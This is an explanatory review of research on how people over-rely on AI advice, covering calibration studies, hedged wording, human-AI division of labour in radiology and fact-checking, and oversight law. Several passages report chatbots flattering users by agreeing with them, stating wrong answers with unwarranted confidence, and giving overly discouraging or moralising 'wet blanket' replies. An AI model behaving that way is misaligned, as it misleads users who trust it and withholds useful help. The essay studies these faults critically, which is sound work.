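Saying "I don't know" takes almost no effort, unlike checking an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studies whether people still say it when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that written sources rarely mention, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

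In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could choose whether to ask for the AI's answer. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
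|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI answered more questions but got 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The AI therefore led some people to get questions wrong that they would have answered correctly alone. In the second experiment, it also raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

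Payment made people more careful. In the third experiment, which reminded them of the payment at every question, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. In that experiment and the last, people with the AI also declined more often when they were paid. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment combined payment with feedback, but here payment reduced reliance without feedback, which supports the idea that reliance is partly a choice.

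However, payment reversed only a small part of the AI's effect. In the third experiment, people with the AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it, and their accuracy remained well below the other group's 27%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they found no reliable sign of this in any of the three experiments. Larger payments might have had a larger effect.

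Participants' confidence can explain why so few of them declined to answer, but the effort of checking can't, because declining required no checking. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they have more than a 50% chance of being right. In the second experiment, paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If that had been their chance of being right, they could have expected to gain 4.7 cents per question by answering. At their actual accuracy, they would have lost about 6.4 cents. They may have weighed the options sensibly, but with a badly mistaken belief about the AI.

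Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, since they received no feedback and the researchers had picked questions on which this AI would fail. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer.

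The experiments also can't show how much harm this behaviour does in ordinary use. If an AI is usually right, replacing "I don't know" with its answer will usually be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people give up "I don't know" as readily with such an AI. They also did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's answers in the experiments had looked for the right ones elsewhere.

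## The view that the AI's way of answering misleads people

People need some idea of how likely an answer is to be wrong to decide whether it is worth checking. Chatbot users often have little except the answer itself to judge by. If someone asks when a local bridge opened, "It opened in 1932" reads the same whether the date is right or made up.

On this view, people who overrely on AI read its answers but judge them as they would a human adviser's. Colleagues usually show when they are guessing, so it is reasonable to trust them when they sound sure. Chatbots often sound as sure when they are wrong as when they are right, so the same habit misleads their users. If this view is right, developers could prevent much of this overreliance by training models to answer differently.

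### Confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how much the opening phrase of an answer affects whether people rely on it. The table shows the share of people who relied on the answer.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
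| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "I'm not sure" and "I'm sure" is very large. People can clearly interpret such expressions of confidence, at least when they have little else to judge by.

According to *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), researchers have consistently found that language models make assertive statements when, given the evidence, they should hedge or not answer.

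### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information gets lost between the model and the user. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates as it produces text, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its short answer was true and used the probability of "true".

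Researchers measured people's confidence by showing 122 participants a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then asking how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, their confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

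The study's design may partly explain the overestimation. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The design explains less well why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because a wide spread of easy and hard questions should have made that easier.

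In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. With GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They seem to have taken the extra words as a sign of quality.

To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings where it happened to match, such as those where "I am not sure" introduced an answer the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling which answers were right.

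But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Honest wording can show people which answers to doubt, but most participants knew too little about the subjects to choose better ones. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models to produce the kind of reply people prefer when comparing several. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models learn to write them even when the answer is doubtful. The other is that a model writes its answer first and then produces text that fits it, so its explanation defends the answer. The earlier finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their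 own fits the second reason, but the experiments tested neither.

### Agreement and a human-like manner

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this reinforces what people already believe and discourages them from examining it. They do not measure the harm, but the example of the person and the first AI shows what kind to expect. The two initially disagreed on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI now gives in on half of those.

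| | AI answers independently | AI gives in on half of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 65 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Best possible combination | 90 | 80 |
| Right when the two agree | 86% | 76% |

A person who blindly follows the AI now loses only 5 right answers instead of 10, so the AI has become safer by the usual measures. But the person also has 10 fewer chances to be corrected, and the AI's agreement is weaker evidence that the person is right. Measures that count only disagreements, such as relative self-reliance, would not capture this harm.

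A human-like manner may mislead people more generally. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that language normally comes from people and expresses what they believe and understand. Text that resembles human language therefore gives a strong impression of a mind behind the words, much as people see faces in clouds. Users credited even ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, with understanding. People may form this impression even when they know they are talking to a computer program.

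That review explains why people see understanding in a chatbot, but not how much more they rely on it as a result. The most direct evidence is the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux described earlier, in which people relied more on an AI presented as a chatbot than on an impersonal "black box". However, the experiment changed several human-like features at once.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

If users judge answers by their wording, changing only the wording should change what they do. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with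 an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
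| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Across all eight questions, the first-person group was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group was right 67.9% of the time, which was not reliably different from either figure, so the evidence that first-person hedges protect people better than impersonal ones is weak. Neither hedging group did better than people without AI, who were right 74.2% of the time.

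The two kinds of hedge may work differently. Impersonal hedges seem to have mainly affected how people treated the hedged answers. People in the first-person group also rejected more of the wrong answers that had no hedge, so they may have become warier of the whole system. Consistent with this, 20.7% of them mentioned the AI's own limitations when asked why it expressed uncertainty, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. They were also less keen to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no hedges.

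A common objection to hedging is that it drives people away from right answers, and the table gives this some support. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, impersonal hedges improve people's answers overall only if the AI is wrong on more than about 43% of the answers it hedges. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 26%. These estimates are rough, but they show why hedging can do more harm than good when the AI is usually right on the answers it hedges.

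The experiment is good evidence that wording affects reliance, because everything else in the answers stayed the same. With a first-person hedge, the share of people who said they had searched the web rose from 23% to 34%. This doesn't rule out the rival views, because the hedge may have interrupted people who would otherwise have accepted the answer without thinking, or convinced them that a search was worth the effort.

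More detailed signals of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often overall, without helping them detect errors. Marking the uncertain relations within an answer did not increase agreement, but it led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have relied on the markings instead of checking the answer themselves.

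### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. Theta was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

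| Theta's reply | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions with surprising answers. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, as they often do in older decision aids. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

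Most of that benefit seems to have come from the minority of participants who opened the sources. Every participant saw sources on four questions, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them and about 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The links also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although only 32% of people's answers with sources were right.

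These sources were real and mostly accurate. Fabricated or irrelevant sources might increase overreliance, because several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still followed 70% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. That seems sensible, but the contradictions all occurred on the same three questions, and people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers.

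Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested a different way to make a model's explanations less one-sided, by having the model argue both for and against a claim. In experiments with 80 people who checked factual claims, those who read a one-sided explanation were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Reading both sides reduced this overreliance, though people still did no better than with the search engine.

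### How well current models express uncertainty

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number and compare it with the results. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions, which ranged from calculations to facts that nobody could know without having been there. They used the Brier score, averaged over all answers:

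Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

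Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Five models did worse than the guesser, but they were not necessarily badly calibrated, because the score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. Low accuracy alone can't explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, because stating 50% for every answer would have given it 0.25.

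*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found large differences in calibration between leading models. Claude Fable 5 was fairly well calibrated, while GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. In one set of 123 answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 a confidence of at least 90%, and about 22 of those were wrong. It gave the other five a lower confidence, and four of those were wrong. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught four errors and missed about 22.

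Users rarely see such numbers unless they ask for them, so the words models use to express confidence matter more, and current models look weaker at choosing them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the other replies contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think".

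For GPT-5, that average was off by about 11 percentage points on new questions from the same task and by 26 points on other tasks. A user who learned what "I think" meant in its answers about history could therefore be badly wrong about what it meant in its answers about medicine. The models also used different phrases at nearly the same level of confidence, so a change from "probably" to "possibly" might mean very little.

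Another study of risk communication, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), found that GPT-5.4 did well at choosing words for how likely something was. But it described the uncertainty of an estimate in moderate terms regardless of the actual uncertainty. The scoring penalised models for avoiding extreme words, although avoiding them may sometimes be reasonable caution.

A hedge is useful only if most correct answers appear without it. If every answer comes with the same mild caveat, users can't tell from it which answers to doubt, and they have good reason to ignore it. The experiments on hedging and sources each lasted a single session, so they can't show how quickly users start to ignore repeated caveats.

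### What AI companies test for

AI companies now try to train several of these faults out of their models. OpenAI reported progress in reducing fabrication and sycophancy in GPT-5. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better on both than its predecessor, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training a model to agree less may therefore make it negative when it should be accurate. Anthropic also tests whether a model expresses appropriate uncertainty and whether it gives in to pressure from the user, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

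OpenAI uses the word "reliance" more narrowly, for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test for replies that encourage such dependence. In August 2026, the company listed emotional reliance among the areas where it sets stricter limits for users under 18. The test does not cover most of the overreliance that experiments measure, because someone can follow a wrong tax calculation without any attachment to the chatbot.

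Microsoft (2024) has published design guidance on the wider problem of appropriate reliance. A company has to observe users as well as grade replies to find out whether better model behavior makes users' reliance more appropriate, because a model could express its uncertainty more accurately while its users accept just as many wrong answers.

### Errors the model cannot flag

A model can signal doubt only about errors that it has some way to detect. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Developers can correct the stated confidence by testing the model on questions with known answers, but it is still less informative on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

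Models have some useful information about their own errors, so the objection is too strong if it denies this. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than users could. But when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one still had the higher probability about a quarter of the time. Even a model whose wording matched these probabilities perfectly would therefore sometimes express high confidence in a wrong answer.

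Better hedging could make those remaining mistakes more dangerous if people assume that an answer without a hedge is safe. The medical experiment shows no sign of this. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen impersonal hedges on other answers were right about as often as people who had seen none, and those who had seen first-person hedges were right more often. But the hedges were random and participants received no feedback, so they had no reason to learn that unhedged answers were safer. Regular users of a model whose hedges were usually justified would have such a reason.

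## The view that the better of the two should decide alone

Even if an AI expressed its doubts perfectly, people would still have to decide what to do about them, and they often decide badly. Some researchers conclude that the problem is having people review the AI's answers. If an AI is better than its users at a task, users who review every answer get many more chances to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

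On this view, if the person or the AI is better at a kind of case, that one should decide it alone. Interfaces that compare the two on each case don't go this far, because they leave the decision with the person. When only one of them decides, nobody has to choose between their own answer and the AI's, so nobody can accept a wrong answer from the AI when they would have been right without it. But whoever divides the work has to know in advance which cases each handles better.

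### When working together helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

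| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have done better alone than the two did together. Comparing against the better one is slightly too strict, because choosing whichever side scored higher also selects for some good luck. But that luck can't explain why the result depended so heavily on which side was stronger.

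One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews that might be fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Since 69% is below the AI's 73%, people overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly on the reviews, so their main problem, compared with always following it, was underreliance.

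Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the tasks may have differed in other ways, such as how much people's errors overlapped with the AI's.

The meta-analysis gives stronger evidence against having people review everything than for dividing the work. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the plausible range ran from −0.42 to +0.87.

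The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). This time, dividing the work between them was associated with better results in both comparisons. The researchers treat that finding as exploratory because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

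Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone, so most studies of generative AI can't show whether the person should have been involved.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for separating the work. Martin's calibration study used data from their experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI received only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of the conditions being assessed.

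The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history improved their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

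Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors that together explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated its estimate as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same image. The model that best fitted their behaviour was:

log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

The log-odds of a probability are ln(chance ÷ (1 − chance)). The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its estimate minus the log-odds for an average patient. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. The AI puts one patient's chance at 40%, while the radiologist, who has read the history, puts it at 10%. The AI's evidence is then 1.79 and the radiologist's own log-odds are −2.20. The formula gives log-odds of −1.47, or a chance of about 19%.

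That may be too much or too little, depending on what the AI detected. If it responded to a shadow that the radiologist had already seen and could explain from the history, it added no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 10%. If it detected something the radiologist had missed, the radiologist should probably have moved further. The same habit can therefore lead the radiologist to rely on the AI too much for one patient and too little for the next.

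The researchers then calculated who should decide whether each patient had cloudy patches in the lungs, given the AI's estimate, the harm from mistakes and a cost of $10 for each radiologist's reading. If a missed case cost less than about $100, the AI would decide nearly every case. If a missed case was extremely costly, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases, but would see the AI's estimate in only a few of them.

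This argument for separation is conditional. If people combined the two sources of information correctly, they would work with the AI on many more cases under the same calculation, so better training could change the recommendation. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they received only the cases selected for them.

One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. They propose three arrangements, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). The AI could prepare the patient's background before the radiologist reads the image, or the radiologist could read the image first and leave the report to the AI. The third option is to assign some cases to the AI alone, some to a radiologist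 alone and the rest to both.

### Learning which cases to hand over

Allocating whole cases requires a rule for deciding who gets which. Computer scientists call this algorithmic triage, or learning to defer. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Collect cases with known answers, together with the AI's answer to each and the answer a person gave without help.
2. Train a program to estimate, from the features of a case or the AI's confidence, how likely each of them is to be right.
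3. Send each new case to the one with the better chance, after allowing for the cost of the person's time.
4. Keep measuring both, because a new model or a different mix of cases can change which is better.

In an invented example, a program sorts 100 insurance claims by the AI's confidence.

| AI's confidence | Claims | AI right | Person right | Who decides | Right after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
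| High | 60 | 57 | 48 | AI | 57 |
| Medium | 25 | 19 | 18 | AI | 19 |
| Low | 15 | 8 | 11 | Person | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 77 | – | 87 |

Dividing the claims between the person and the AI gives a higher score than either reaches alone, and nobody has to recognise a wrong answer. The person also reads 15 claims instead of 100. But nobody checks the AI's 85 decisions, nine of which are wrong.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division on people. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the chance that each statement was true. In a first experiment, 1,501 people saw this estimate for every statement. They would have done better by following the estimate when it was below 33% or above 69%, but they did better than the AI when it was in between.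 For example, they were right 62% of the time when the estimate was 50%.

The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, then tried them in a second experiment with new participants.

| Who decides | Right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
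| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to the AI or having people review them all. The last two rows did not differ reliably, so showing people the AI's estimate added almost nothing once the AI had taken the statements it was confident about. This supports the idea that people and AI can do better by splitting the statements than by working on the same ones.

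The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points. Little more was possible, since a program that combined people's own estimates with the AI's in the best way would have reached only 75.3%. People's main mistake, unlike the radiologists', was being far too sure of their own information. They gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight.

### A division of labour in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial there that divided the work between radiologists and an AI, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and it helped the radiologists detect cancer. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this procedure or to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's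 *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Radiologists working with the AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under double reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received the all-clear (the specificity), according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes earlier reports from the trial, in which the AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%.

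The most important test of safety was the number of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The difference could be due to chance. But if radiologists had become careless about mammograms that the AI sent to a single reader, one would expect more interval cancers with the AI, and the number did not rise.

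These figures imply that screening with the AI found roughly 75 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Without the AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

The trial is strong evidence that an AI can decide where people should spend their attention. It doesn't show that an AI can safely decide alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of the AI's help with detection. Rajpurkar and Topol propose going further, by letting an AI clear normal images by itself and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

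### When the AI is usually better

A division of labour can quickly become outdated as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. They assumed that people would respond to a given estimate as they had in 2024, and predicted the results for 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
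|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people review everything would have slightly improved the older model's results, but it would make the newer model's results 3.4 points worse. The best division of work with the newer model would still give people about one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a point.

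Even that comparison may overstate how well people do relative to the model. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model's true accuracy is well above 86%.

Overreliance needs a different meaning when the AI is this much better. If an AI is right on 95 of 100 questions and a person on 75, and their errors are independent, the person would be right on about four of the AI's five mistakes. A person who reviews every answer and corrects those four mistakes gains nothing if they also overrule four of the AI's 95 right answers. If the person can't tell which answers to doubt, always following the AI is the best policy. But the simplest measure of overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and a person who follows this policy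 gets the worst possible score, 100%.

In that situation, it is more useful to ask whether someone has given the AI the wrong kind of case. People can overrely on the AI by giving it work they still do better themselves, or by continuing to give it work after the cases have changed. Even an attentive user is unlikely to notice either mistake from single answers, but an organisation could find both by regularly comparing the AI's results with those of people working alone.

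### Errors that nobody sees

The first objection to this view is that when only one party decides a case, nobody else can correct a mistake. In the insurance example, if their errors were independent, the person would have been right on about seven of the nine claims that the AI got wrong. Dividing the claims loses those corrections but avoids a larger number of mistaken ones. This is better on average, but the people with those nine claims still get the wrong decision.

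Errors that people and AI share are even harder to find, because the program learns from answers that people have labelled as correct. The radiology experiment used the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer. If all five tend to overlook a faint sign of disease, an AI that also overlooks it will look accurate, and the program will send the AI more of those patients. Reviewing every answer would not help, since the reviewer would overlook the same sign. Finding such errors requires evidence that does not come from the labels, such as the interval cancers in the Swedish trial.

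Designers can also reduce the overlap. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and the fact-checking studies, suggests training AI to focus on information people are not already using. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful to the person working with it.

Dividing cases by average accuracy can also be unfair. Ferrario and colleagues warn that good overall results can hide higher error rates for some groups. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 95% of 900 majority-group patients and 80% of 100 minority-group patients, while doctors correctly diagnose 90% and 88%. The AI is more accurate overall (93.5% versus 89.8%), so a program that ignores the groups would send every patient to the AI. Eight more minority-group patients would then get a wrong diagnosis than if doctors had diagnosed them.

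### Accountability and the duty of oversight

Another reply is that some decisions need a person who is accountable for them, even if the AI is more accurate. A patient or a rejected loan applicant may want someone who can explain the decision and has the authority to change it.

European law supports this to some extent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, describes the main rules. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems and expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. To avoid that restriction, a human reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to judge it.

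People can oversee an AI effectively without reading every answer. A hospital could monitor the AI's results, return a type of case to staff and switch the system off, which may protect patients better than a tired reviewer would. The privacy rule is a more direct obstacle to letting an AI decide alone, because it concerns the individual decision. It could apply to an AI that rejects loan applications alone, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than any loan officer.

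A legal requirement for a capable reviewer doesn't guarantee that the review will improve the decision. If people reviewing a stronger AI tend to make its answers worse, requiring their involvement makes decisions less accurate. The right to an explanation and an appeal may justify that loss of accuracy. One compromise is to let the AI make routine decisions in a person's favour, such as approving a claim, and leave rejections to people.

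### Losing the ability to check

The third reply is that people who stop doing a task lose the ability to do it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. If an organisation hands most of its cases to an AI, its staff may be unable to take them back after a few years. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may no longer notice when an important clause is missing.

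Recent evidence from education supports part of this argument. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ten years of data from an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to the graph problems. Answer times showed no such drop in supervised tests, where students could not easily use AI.

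The students also seem to have learned less. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly in a supervised test fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have had a 70% chance would now have about a 64% chance. The plausible range for the fall in odds is wide, from 2% to 44%, and the platform did not record who used AI. But a general decline in mathematics teaching would not easily explain why the change was concentrated in the problems that chatbots can solve.

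Rismanchian and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

Both studies concern people who were still learning. An experienced radiologist may lose a skill much more slowly than a student fails to acquire one. The evidence is therefore more worrying for future reviewers than for current ones, since a trainee who never reads ordinary X-rays alone may never become expert enough to read difficult ones.

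The loss of skill is also an objection to having people review every case, because someone who always starts from the AI's answer gets little practice. Dividing the cases between people and the AI leaves people some to decide alone. But these are mostly the cases on which the AI is uncertain, and people may need to see many ordinary cases to recognise unusual ones.

Organisations can deliberately assign people practice, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. In the insurance example, sending five of the 60 high-confidence claims to the person instead of the AI would mean an average of 0.75 fewer right answers per 100 claims. If the organisation picked those five at random and recorded the AI's answers too, it would also learn whether the AI was still better at such claims.

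## Whether people can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones

Dividing cases between people and AI makes most sense if people can't spot the AI's mistakes. If they can, having them review its answers should make decisions more accurate. Otherwise, the only remedies are to give people better information about each answer or to divide the cases.

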